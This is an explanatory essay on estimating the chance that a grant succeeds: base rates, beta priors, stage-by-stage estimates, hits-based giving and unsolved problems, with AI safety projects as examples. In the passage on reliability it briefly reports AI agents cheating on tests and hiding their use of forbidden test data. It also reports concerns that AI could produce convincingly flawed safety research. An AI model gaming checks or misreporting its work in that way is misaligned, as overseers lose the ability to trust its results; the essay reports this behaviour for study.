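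### A policy campaign

A third applicant wants $300,000 to campaign for a law that would require outside inspections of the most powerful AI models. The records in the table don't cover changes in the law, but *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that lobbyists worked on in Washington under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. Policy did not change on about 60% of them.

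Campaigners for change got what they wanted on at most the other 40% of issues, because some of the changes must have disappointed the people who asked for them. With 98 issues, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 30% to 50%. A group that wants to stop a new law has much better odds, since it wins whenever nothing changes. A funder therefore needs separate success rates for the two kinds of campaign.

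On the other tests, the record is probably too favorable to the applicant. Lobbyists were already working on every issue in it, while many proposals never get that far. Most issues also involved several organisations, and $300,000 would pay for only a small part of such an effort. The issues date from around 2000, and a rate for the US Congress may not hold for a state legislature or another country.

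The foundation also needs to know how much the grant would raise the chance of a law. Baumgartner and colleagues found that differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Money may matter more on an issue where nobody else is lobbying for safety, but another $300,000 could have almost no effect on a crowded one. If the grant raises the chance of a law from 38% to 40%, the grant model uses the increase of two percentage points. The law would then have to be worth $15 million to the foundation ($300,000 / 0.02) for the grant to break even.

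Campaigners often propose easier goals, such as signatures from politicians or a hearing in parliament. These are reasonable milestones, and a funder can forecast them, but their success rates will be higher than that of new laws. A law can also fail to achieve its purpose if nobody enforces it.

### Do the old rates still hold?

A base rate is useful only if new projects succeed about as often as old ones did. In mathematics, that stopped being true in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. A forecast based on the older record would have predicted at most one solution in those six months.

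OpenAI's release of October 2026 is more useful for setting a new rate, because the number of problems attempted is known. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published papers on 372 of them, or 9%. Of those 372, 63% are counted as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. The success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. The difference may come from the choice of problems or the amount of computing power, so even an AI system's success rate depends on the reference class.

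Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, including them multiplies the cost per result by nearly 11, to about $1,000 to $11,000. The true average may be higher, because at least one of the most important results needed more than the standard procedure. Even so, few research grants are that small.

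AI has also made progress on some problems in AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults of language models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their results for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

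share achieved = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 had achieved half of the possible improvement. A method got an overall score of zero unless it improved the model's score on every one of three to five tests. For each of the ten faults, the model trained with the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

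Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

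For a funder, the number of ideas tried matters more than the result of the contest. The agents succeeded on all ten faults, but that is not the success rate of a single idea. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so a team can afford to try many ideas and keep the best. A human team with money for only one or two attempts should expect a much lower success rate.

Other evidence suggests that AI has not yet made whole research programs much faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of the work. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster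 Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports his statement and cites the October report's figures that AI was writing more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up some steps and people remain the bottleneck in others. If half of a project's work becomes ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, the project takes 55% of its original time, which is less than a twofold speedup. Things may also have changed between September and November. The October report is better evidence for a base rate because it assesses the whole process, while Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of the effect and had a commercial reason to emphasise it.

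### Do the gains reach users?

A computer or a fixed test can check the successes in mathematics and on the ten faults. Uptake is slower and harder to see. A few days after OpenAI released its results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications. He expects some eventually, if people understand the ideas behind the proofs or leave understanding them to AI.

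DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that a flood of papers will exhaust the limited attention available for this. They have defended a similar view of proof since 1979, and they don't count how many of the new results mathematicians have taken up. Researchers can also take up results quickly. Within days of the release, Leech and colleagues could point to follow-up work on a result limiting where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie.

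Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic superseded that result about the zeta function by using the company's Claude models to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, which implies it. Similarly, if a safety tool takes two years to build, AI companies may have something better by the time it is ready, so adoption rates from older projects could be too high to use as estimates for slow projects today.

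AI may change the inspection tool's costs more than its chance of adoption. In the earlier example, 80% of comparable teams finished their tools and a leading user adopted one in three of those, for a 27% chance of uptake. If AI raised the completion rate to 95%, the chance of uptake would be about 32%. Even if every team finished, it would be only 33%, still below the break-even probability of 40%. But if AI halved the project's cost to $150,000, the break-even probability would fall to 20%, so the grant would pass even with the original 27% chance of uptake.

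However, cheaper development helps everyone else too. If an AI company can build a tool itself in a few weeks, the grant model's assumption that nobody would build it without the foundation's money is less likely to hold. The number of competing tools may also grow faster than the number of people who can evaluate them. Suppose AI companies have time to adopt ten outside tools a year. If the number of finished tools rises from 30 to 120, the adoption rate falls from one in three to one in twelve, even if the tools are just as good.

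Research is hardest to compare with past projects when nobody can easily check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The reported success rate would then rise even if the true rate stayed the same. Even with fixed tests, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to hide the use of forbidden test data. When projects rely heavily on AI, a funder should count a result as a success only after someone independent has checked it, and should calculate their success rate separately from that of older projects.

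## How is a base rate turned into a probability for one grant?

A funder first decides how much weight to give the past cases, then adjusts their success rate for what it knows about the new project. For the team with the inspection tool, this raises a past rate of 25% to about 33%, which is far below the 70% the team claims and below the 40% required for the grant. But a few reasonable changes to the inputs would reverse the decision, so it matters which inputs are supported by evidence.

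The inputs for this grant are invented to illustrate the method:

| Illustrative input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the grant | $300,000 |
| Value of adoption by a leading AI company or government institute | $750,000 |
| Break-even probability | 40% |
| Applicant's estimate | 70% |
| Comparable funded projects that won a leading user | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Weight given to those projects | 12 cases |
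| The team's earlier tools that won a leading user | 2 of 3 |

### A past rate as a distribution

The class has a success rate of 25%, but this team's chance could be higher or lower. A beta distribution describes that uncertainty with two numbers, a and b, which act like counts of past successes and failures. Each possible success rate p gets a relative likelihood of

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

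The distribution's mean is a / (a + b). The sum a + b is its effective sample size, the number of past cases it is equivalent to.

The foundation keeps the 25% rate but counts the 48 projects as 12 cases, so it enters three successes and nine failures, which gives a Beta(3, 9) distribution. This distribution has a mean of 25% and a 90% interval from about 8% to 47%. It gives about a 12% chance that the team's true rate is above 40%.

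Prieto used beta distributions to show the uncertainty in each row of Open Philanthropy's forecasting record. He started with one success and one failure, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then added the real counts. Five of the eight forecasts above 90% came true, which gives Beta(6, 4), with a 90% interval of about 34% to 83%. The foundation doesn't need to add the initial success and failure, because its class of past projects already provides a starting point.

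### How much weight the class deserves

The 48 projects would deserve their full weight only if this team's chance were the same as the average for the class. The foundation has two reasons to doubt the 25%. With 48 cases, chance alone makes the measured rate uncertain by about 6 percentage points. The team may also differ from the average project in the class, and the foundation guesses that this adds a typical error of 10 points. Together the two errors come to about 12 points (√(6² + 10²)), which converts into a weight:

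weight = rate × (1 − rate) / error² − 1 = 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.12² − 1 ≈ 12

A larger class reduces only the chance error. With 10,000 past projects, that error would almost disappear, but the 10 points would remain, and the class would still be worth only about 18 cases. A large class of dissimilar projects should therefore get far less weight than its size suggests.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they use old trials to reduce the number of patients who get a placebo in a new one. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) discusses a trial of a drug for a chronic inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials had given a placebo to 513 patients, and the share who improved ranged from 12% to 37% across trials. Because the trials differed so much, the 513 patients provided only as much information as about 26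 to 38 patients in the new trial, depending on how closely the statisticians approximated the distribution.

The company that ran the trial had used a somewhat larger prior, Beta(11, 32), which carries as much weight as data from 43 patients (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019, *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*). It then gave the drug to 24 people and the placebo to only six, one of whom improved.

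*On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) has a similar example from bowel disease, in which four earlier trials with 363 patients were worth only about 21 patients. If trials varied as much as the statisticians had assumed beforehand, the earlier trials could not have been worth more than about 23 patients, however many they had included.

A funder can also choose the discount directly. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews the "power prior", which multiplies the influence of past data by a number between 0 and 1. With a weight of one quarter, the foundation's 48 projects count as 12. The funder still has to use judgment to choose the weight, but if it writes the number down, it can't quietly change it for a team it likes.

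### The team's own record

Suppose the team has built three earlier tools, and a leading company or institute adopted two of them. The foundation updates its beta distribution by adding the two successes to a and the one failure to b, following the rule in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Beta(3, 9) becomes Beta(5, 10), with a mean of 33% and a 90% interval of about 15% to 54%.

The new mean is an average of the class's 25% and the team's 67%, weighted by 12 cases and three. It can also be written in the form of Kahneman and Tversky's correction:

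25% + 3/15 × (67% − 25%) = 33%

The r of their formula is here 0.2, because the team's record supplies three of the 15 cases. The table shows how the result changes if the foundation has more or less confidence that the class resembles the team:

| Typical error in applying the class's rate to this team | Weight of the class | Probability after the team's record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 74 cases | 27% |
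| 12 points | 12 cases | 33% |
| 20 points | about 4 cases | 44% |

The grant passes if the reference class is given the weight of fewer than about five cases. A foundation that has found only loosely related projects could therefore reasonably fund the team based on three earlier tools, although three cases are very little evidence.

It should first check that the list is complete and that both successes were real uptake and not just downloads. If the team left out two tools that nobody adopted, its record is two of five, and the estimate falls to 29%.

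### What the applicant's 70% is worth

The team's own estimate is evidence too, but its value depends on how often teams that go on to fail make the same claim. The odds form of Bayes' rule is convenient here:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often successful applicants make a given claim than unsuccessful ones. A 25% chance equals odds of 1:3. If the ratio is 1.5, the odds become 1.5:3, or 1:2, which is a probability of 33%.

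The same calculation works with counts. Of 100 applicants, 25 will succeed and 75 will fail. Suppose 60% of those who will succeed and 40% of those who will fail claim a chance of success of 70% or more. That makes 15 confident applicants who succeed and 30 who fail, so a confident applicant's chance of success is 15 in 45.

The ratio would have to be 2 to raise this applicant's probability to the break-even point of 40%, and 7 to justify accepting the applicant's own estimate of 70%. Ratios that high are hard to believe, because in the survey of new business owners, confidence had almost nothing to do with preparation. If confidence is unrelated to success, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 25%. The ratio of 1.5 is a guess until a funder measures it by recording every applicant's estimate and later checking who succeeded.

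The team's record has already raised the odds to 1:2, or 33%. The team may be confident because two of its earlier tools found users, and if so, its claim repeats evidence that the foundation has already counted. The foundation should then use the ratio for confidence among teams with similar records, which is probably closer to 1. A ratio of 1.1 raises the estimate to only about 35%. Multiplying by 1.5 instead would count the same evidence twice and give odds of 3:4, or 43%, enough to approve the grant.

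References and reviewers' scores can also lead the foundation to count the same evidence twice. If two referees praise the team for the same successful tool, the foundation has evidence of only one success.

### Estimating by stages

A program officer could instead estimate each step towards adoption and multiply:

P(uptake) = P(delivery) × P(result, given delivery) × P(uptake, given result)

Suppose the officer estimates an 80% chance that the team finishes the tool, a 70% chance that the finished tool finds faults other methods miss, and, if it does, a 60% chance that a leading company or institute adopts it. Multiplying these gives about a 34% chance that all three happen.

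This is close to the earlier 33%, but doesn't independently confirm it. In an earlier example, leading users adopted one in three finished tools. The officer's figures imply 42% (0.70 × 0.60), partly because the officer knows two of the team's earlier tools found users.

One reason to write the stages down is that people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads. Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between gambles in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), and Tversky and Kahneman describe some of the choices in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. People also underrated the chance of at least one success in several tries. Tversky and Kahneman thought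 that overrating the chance of several successes in a row helps to explain planners' optimism.

A later experiment, reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), measured the size of the error. In it, 29 students watched marbles being drawn from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, or given kinds from two boxes at once. On average, their estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for one box and 17 or 18 points too high for two. Seeing more draws did not reduce the error for two boxes. In another experiment, the error was smaller when participants could see the probabilities of the single events.

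Most of the students seemed to average the two probabilities, with extra weight on the lower one, when they should have multiplied them. The model that Nilsson and colleagues tested puts 80% of the weight on the lower number. An officer who combined an 80% chance of delivery with a 42% chance of adoption in this way would get 50% instead of the correct 34%, and the grant would pass because of that error.

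### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a project into stages can also make its chances look too low. If the officer listed five stages and gave each an 80% chance, the product would be 33%. Listing ten stages at 80% each would give 11% for the same project.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, advises against ever estimating a probability by multiplying the chances of successive stages. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

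Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, identifies three errors people make when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They fail to update their estimates for later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 100%, so each added stage lowers the final probability. The first error is the hardest to correct, because people who only imagine a surprising success rarely change their minds as much as people who have seen it.

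The first error can understate a grant's chance of success. Suppose half of all teams are strong and have a 90% chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half are weak and have a 70% chance at each. About 38% of teams will pass all five stages, the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.7⁵. Raising the average chance per stage, 80%, to the fifth power gives only 33%. This is too low because strong teams are more likely to survive the early stages, so teams that reach the fifth stage have about an 85% chance of passing it, on average.

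The third error matters because small differences multiply. With five stages, the grant breaks even at 83.3% per stage:

| Chance at each of five stages | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|
| 75% | 24% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 85% | 44% |
| 93% | 70% |

Few people can tell 80% from 83% by intuition. The dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* describes a more extreme case with 24 stages. If each stage has a probability of 95%, the overall probability is 29%. If the correct overall probability were 90%, each stage would need a probability of about 99.6%, which most people would hesitate to write down.

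Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier stages and had looked for other routes without finding a plausible one. He conceded that his first version had left too much room for failure from "other" causes, and that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. But he thought the method was still good because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. He added that businesses routinely use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, and that it works better there than a single overall guess.

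In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time. One person's memory is weak evidence, as are two examples of failure. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate the inputs well. The method works well for websites, perhaps because they have counts for each step. A funder should likewise use a few stages for which it has records, such as the share of finished tools that found a user, and avoid splitting them further. If the product is far from the class's overall rate, the funder should look for the reason before trusting either figure.

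The officer can add other routes to success at the end. Suppose that if the planned route fails, there is still a 5% chance that a company will adopt the team's method in some other way. A 33% chance of success then becomes 33% + 5% × 67%, or about 36%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite mistake of listing so many routes that success looks likely. Ten independent routes at 5% each would give a 40% chance of success, enough to justify the grant even without the team's plan.

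### Combining several classes

The foundation may have more than one plausible class. For the inspection tool, the two best were the early awards from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), with a success rate of 22%, and DARPA's programs from 1991, with 67%. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

| Weight on DIV | Weight on DARPA | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 22% |
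| 90% | 10% | 26% |
| 75% | 25% | 33% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% |

The grant passes if DARPA gets more than about 40% of the weight. But if only widespread or important use counts as adoption, DARPA's rate is also 22%, and the weights make no difference.

If the foundation accepts the 67% and gives DIV three-quarters of the weight, its starting rate is 33%. One way to include the team's record of two uptakes in three tools is to pool the classes, counting nine cases at DIV's rate and three at DARPA's. Adding the team's record to those 12 cases gives just under 40%.

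A model can instead keep the classes separate, as a mixture of two beta distributions whose weights are the chances that the team belongs to each class. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) explains that new data change the weights as well as the distributions, according to how well each distribution predicted the data. Two uptakes in three are about three times as likely under DARPA's rate as under DIV's. If each class is worth 12 cases, the weight on DARPA rises from 25% to 52%, and the final estimate is 49%.

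So the same evidence can put the estimate above or below the break-even point, depending on whether the foundation believes the team's chances lie between those of the two classes or match those of one class. Three earlier tools are a poor basis for deciding which is true, and evidence of a committed user would be a better one.

Statisticians often add a broad distribution to a mixture in case none of the past data apply. Weber and colleagues interpret the broad distribution's weight as the probability that the past data are irrelevant. *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* (Whitehead, Wason and colleagues, 2024) develops weights with a similar meaning, so that experts who are not statisticians can suggest values more easily.

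A funder should be careful with this addition. Suppose the foundation goes back to its original class and gives Beta(3, 9) a weight of 80%, with the other 20% on a distribution that treats all success rates as equally likely. That distribution's mean of 50% is generous for a speculative project, and including it raises the estimate after the team's record from 33% to 41%. Allowing for the chance that the class is irrelevant is then enough for the grant to pass. A broad distribution with a mean of 25%, such as Beta(1, 3), gives 35%. In a large clinical trial, the new patients' results would soon outweigh the choice of broad distribution, but the foundation has results from only three tools.

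### Putting the probability into a simulation

The foundation can put the whole distribution into a simulation. In each round, a computer draws a success rate from Beta(5, 10) and a value of success from another distribution, multiplies them and subtracts the cost. The average over thousands of rounds estimates the grant's expected value.

If the success rate and the value are independent, the average will be about the same as if the foundation had entered a fixed 33%, because the mean of the product of two independent quantities is the product of their means. Beta(5, 10) and Beta(50, 100) therefore give the same expected value. The width of the distribution still matters if the foundation expects to learn more before it decides, because new evidence moves a wide distribution further than a narrow one.

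This shortcut fails when the result isn't proportional to the uncertain input. Weber and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, where planners often choose enough patients for an 80% chance of a significant result if the drug works as well as they assume. Suppose there is an even chance that it works that well or not at all, and that a useless drug produces a significant result 2.5% of the time. The trial's chance of success is the average of 80% and 2.5%, or about 41%. If the planners first averaged the drug's effect and then calculated the chance of success, they would get about 29%.

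A grant model needs similar care if harder projects are worth more. Suppose the team is equally likely to face an easy problem, with a one-in-two chance of adoption, or a hard one, with a one-in-six chance. The average chance is one in three. In every row of the table below, the average value of success is $750,000:

| | Value if easy | Value if hard | Average gross value | Expected value after cost |
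|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value | $750,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| Hard problem worth more | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Easy problem worth more | $1,050,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the tool is most likely to succeed when success is worth least. This is plausible if AI companies would have found the easy faults anyway. The third row could apply if companies are keen to adopt the tool because they know their models have serious faults. The simulation should first draw the type of problem, then use the probability and value for that type. If it draws the probability and value separately, it will give minus $50,000 in all three cases.

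### Comparing 70% and 33% with the break-even point

The grant's expected value is $225,000 at the applicant's 70% but minus $50,000 at 33%, so the foundation should decline unless it has a good reason to change an input. If it compares many applications and funds those with the highest estimates, it should be a little stricter, because the highest estimates tend to be too high.

At 33%, the same project would break even at a cost of $250,000. The foundation could also pay in two instalments of $150,000, the first for building and testing the tool and the second for helping companies adopt it. It would pay the second only if the tool finds faults in testing that other methods miss. By the officer's estimates, the chance of that is 56% (0.80 × 0.70), so the expected cost falls to $234,000. The chance of adoption is still about 34%, for a gross value of $252,000. The expected value is now about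 $18,000, so the foundation could fund the project without believing the applicant's 70%.

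## What if the success sought is rare or has never happened?

A grant with a low chance of success can still be worth making if success would be valuable enough. But when successes are rare, a funder has few to count. A fund that has made 50 grants can hardly tell from its own results whether one grant in 50 or one in 200 is a great success, although its grants are worth four times as much in the first case. If nobody has ever solved the problem, there is no success rate to look up, and the funder needs a model of how hard the problem might be. In one such model, a two-year research grant has about a 0.3% chance of solving a problem that 100 years of researchers' work has not solved.

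### The case for funding long shots

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, argued for hits-based giving in a 2016 essay for the organization. He compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder that wants to do as much good as possible has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky suspects that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. A funder that insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for.

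His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the farm research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale could make up for many failures. Venture capital works similarly, with a few companies producing most of the returns.

The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the decision depend on the probability of a very large success. If the risky grant's chance is 2% instead of 10%, it prevents 100 deaths on average, a fifth as many as the safe one. The same error of eight percentage points would matter much less for an ordinary grant, where lowering the chance of success from 60% to 52% reduces the expected benefit by 13%.

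A larger potential success doesn't remove this difficulty. If success would prevent a million deaths, the risky grant would match the safe one in expected deaths prevented if its chance of success were one in 2,000. But no funder has made enough similar grants to tell a chance of one in 2,000 from one in 10,000. Staff forecasts are no substitute, because hardly anyone has tested them at such low probabilities. In the record of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, the lowest probability range runs from 0% to 10% and has only 44 cases.

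We can't estimate the missing rate from famous successes either. Karnofsky concedes that his examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since people forget the failures. He replies that the donors he names would already have been on fairly short lists of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. Short lists limit the number of donors, but a grant model requires the number of hits per grant, and each donor may have made many grants.

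In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Hurford (2016) offered $1,500 to anyone who could answer the title's question. One suggestion was to compare the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations over 25 years with all the money they had spent. A later plan was to have judges compare 40 grants from risk-taking and cautious funders without knowing which funder had made each grant. Hurford reported in August 2017 that the project wasn't feasible, because most foundations had no public digital records of their grants and the records that existed typically began after 2000.

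The funder has since become a little more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the 2016 essay, says that many grants should perform about as well as expected, while a few account for a disproportionate share of the good. It adds that the funder's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. This can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one is estimated to do more good.

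A grant can also do harm, which is easy to miss when comparing grants with venture capital. Investors in a limited company can lose only what they put in. One contributor to the discussion around *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out that a grant's losses aren't limited in this way, since it might intensify competition between AI companies or pay for a dangerous experiment. If Karnofsky's risky grant also had a 2% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its average benefit would fall from 500 deaths prevented to 400.

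### What a small fund can learn from its own record

If each grant has the same independent chance of being a hit, the chance of at least one hit in n grants is

1 − (1 − hit rate)^n

| Grants made | Hit rate 1% | Hit rate 2% | Hit rate 5% | Hit rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 45% | 79% | 96% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 150 | 78% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

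At a hit rate of 2%, a fund with 50 grants has a 64% chance of at least one hit and a 36% chance of none, even if every grant was a good bet. A much worse fund, with a hit rate of 0.5%, would still have a 22% chance of at least one. A donor who gives to whichever fund has had a hit will therefore often choose the worse one.

Suppose a fund has made 30 grants without a success. If its true success rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so rates above 10% are unlikely, but the record can't rule out 5% or 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of grants approximates this upper limit.

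The fund's best estimate is below the limit. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, discusses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for such cases. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at first, and n attempts have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After 30 failures that is 1/32, or about 3%. But few people who fund long shots think a 90% success rate is as likely as a 2% one. If the fund had started from an expected rate of 2%, and given that expectation as much weight as 50 past grants, its estimate would now be 1/80, or about 1.3%. The starting assumption therefore still changes the estimate more than twofold after 30 grants.

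A fund still can't estimate its hit rate precisely after one hit. With one hit in 50 grants, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 0.05% to 11%. To measure a 2% rate to within one percentage point, a fund would need about 15 hits, or about 750 grants. The average value of a hit is even harder to estimate, because one hit may be worth more than all the others together.

Hits can also take years to become visible. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant from 2019 to a side project by some Stanford students, which became MATS, the fellowship for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, while recent cohorts have had around 100 fellows. (The chief executive discloses that his wife now works at MATS.) An evaluator who checked after a year would probably have recorded a small training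 scheme. Many of the funder's most important grantees looked equally unpromising at first, which suggests that staff can't pick out future hits when they approve grants.

A small fund therefore can't learn its hit rate from its own results in any reasonable time. It could learn more by pooling records with other funders, as long as they all agree beforehand on what counts as a hit and include every grant.

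### Does a high success rate mean a timid funder?

If long shots mostly fail, a funder whose projects mostly succeed may be avoiding them. Wagner and Alexander suspected that the managers of the US National Science Foundation's small exploratory grants had remained risk-averse. More than 10% of the projects had produced transformative results, which they thought was more than one might wish from a programme meant to take risks.

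However, timid managers would choose projects with safe and modest results, so they would have many ordinary successes and few transformative ones. A hits-based funder wants a high rate of transformative results. The figure would be a sign of timidity only if the evaluators had called some modest work transformative, which is possible, since they published no full tally.

Good selection would raise the rate too. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposals would be hits, and that a manager can recognise and reject half of the 90 failures while keeping all of the hits. The manager then funds 55 projects, and the hit rate rises from 10% to 18% without any project becoming less ambitious. This explanation fits Wagner and Alexander's finding that the most fruitful ideas came out of a series of discussions between a scientist and a knowledgeable manager. Coefficient Giving also reports that past performance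 predicts future results, which it describes as one of its most consistent findings, but it gives no figures.

Selection alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. To raise the success rate to 10% from the 3% that the National Academies had expected, the managers would have had to reject about 70 of the 97 failures in every 100 proposals while keeping all three successes. Officials at the US Department of Energy had nothing close to that ability, since their rankings of small firms did not predict success. A generous definition of "transformative" probably accounts for some of the difference.

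Wagner and Alexander have better evidence of timidity in the budget. A 2001 review found that the exploratory grants used about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget, when managers could have spent up to 5%. But leaving money unspent is a mistake only if the next projects in line would have been worth funding. Suppose a hit is worth $10 million, each grant costs $300,000, and a fund's 50 grants have a hit rate of 10%. Each grant is then worth $1 million on average. If the next 50 applicants would have a hit rate of 1%, each of those grants would be worth only $100,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the fund is right to stop. To learn whether it is too cautious, a funder should fund a few randomly chosen applicants just below its cutoff and see how they do.

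### Problems that nobody has solved

Suppose a mathematician asks the foundation for $300,000, enough for two researcher-years, to look for a way to prove that an AI system is not hiding its goals. Other people have spent 100 researcher-years on the problem and failed. A success rate of zero would be too pessimistic, since people sometimes solve problems that no one has solved before.

Cotton-Barratt proposed a method for such cases in an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute. The model assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it, and that spending less doesn't even partly solve it. It also assumes that the funder doesn't know the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, the funder should consider no tenfold range more than 30% likely to contain the difficulty.

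The simplest way to represent this ignorance is to spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude. Say that before anyone began, the mathematician's problem could plausibly have needed anything from one to 100,000 researcher-years. That makes five tenfold ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), each with a 20% chance. The 100 failed years rule out the first two, so each of the other three now has a chance of one in three. Doubling the effort from 100 to 200 years covers about 30% of the range from 100 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, and 30% of one third is 10%. In general:

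chance of success = ln(new total effort / effort so far) / ln(upper limit / effort so far)

For the doubling, this is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. For a grant that adds two years, it is ln 1.02 / ln 1,000, or about 0.3%. To break even, the solution would have to be worth about $105 million to the foundation.

Each further doubling adds the same 10 percentage points but takes twice as many researcher-years as the one before, so in the model a grant of a given size is more likely to succeed on a neglected problem. If only 10 researcher-years of work had failed instead of 100, the same grant would have about seven times the chance of success, or 2%.

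The upper limit is a guess, but it matters less than one might expect:

| Upper limit (researcher-years) | Chance if effort doubles | Chance from two more years | Break-even value of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.86% | $35 million |
| 10,000 | 15% | 0.43% | $70 million |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.29% | $105 million |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% | 0.22% | $140 million |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 0.14% | $209 million |

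Between the first row and the last, the upper limit grows 100,000-fold but the grant's chance falls only sixfold, because the formula uses the logarithm of the limit. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar point about whole fields. It estimates that how easily extra work makes progress varies by two to three orders of magnitude in practice, much less than how important or neglected problems are.

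### How far to trust the 0.3%

The table varies only the upper limit. The model's other assumptions can change the answer much more.

The formula gives every extra hour of work some chance of success, which is often wrong. Cotton-Barratt notes that spending another $100 today will not produce a working fusion reactor today. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a related rule, which predicts how long something will last from its age alone, for ignoring known time scales. If specialists agree that the mathematician's problem needs at least 1,000 more researcher-years, the chance that this grant solves it is practically zero, though the grant could still help the field solve it sooner.

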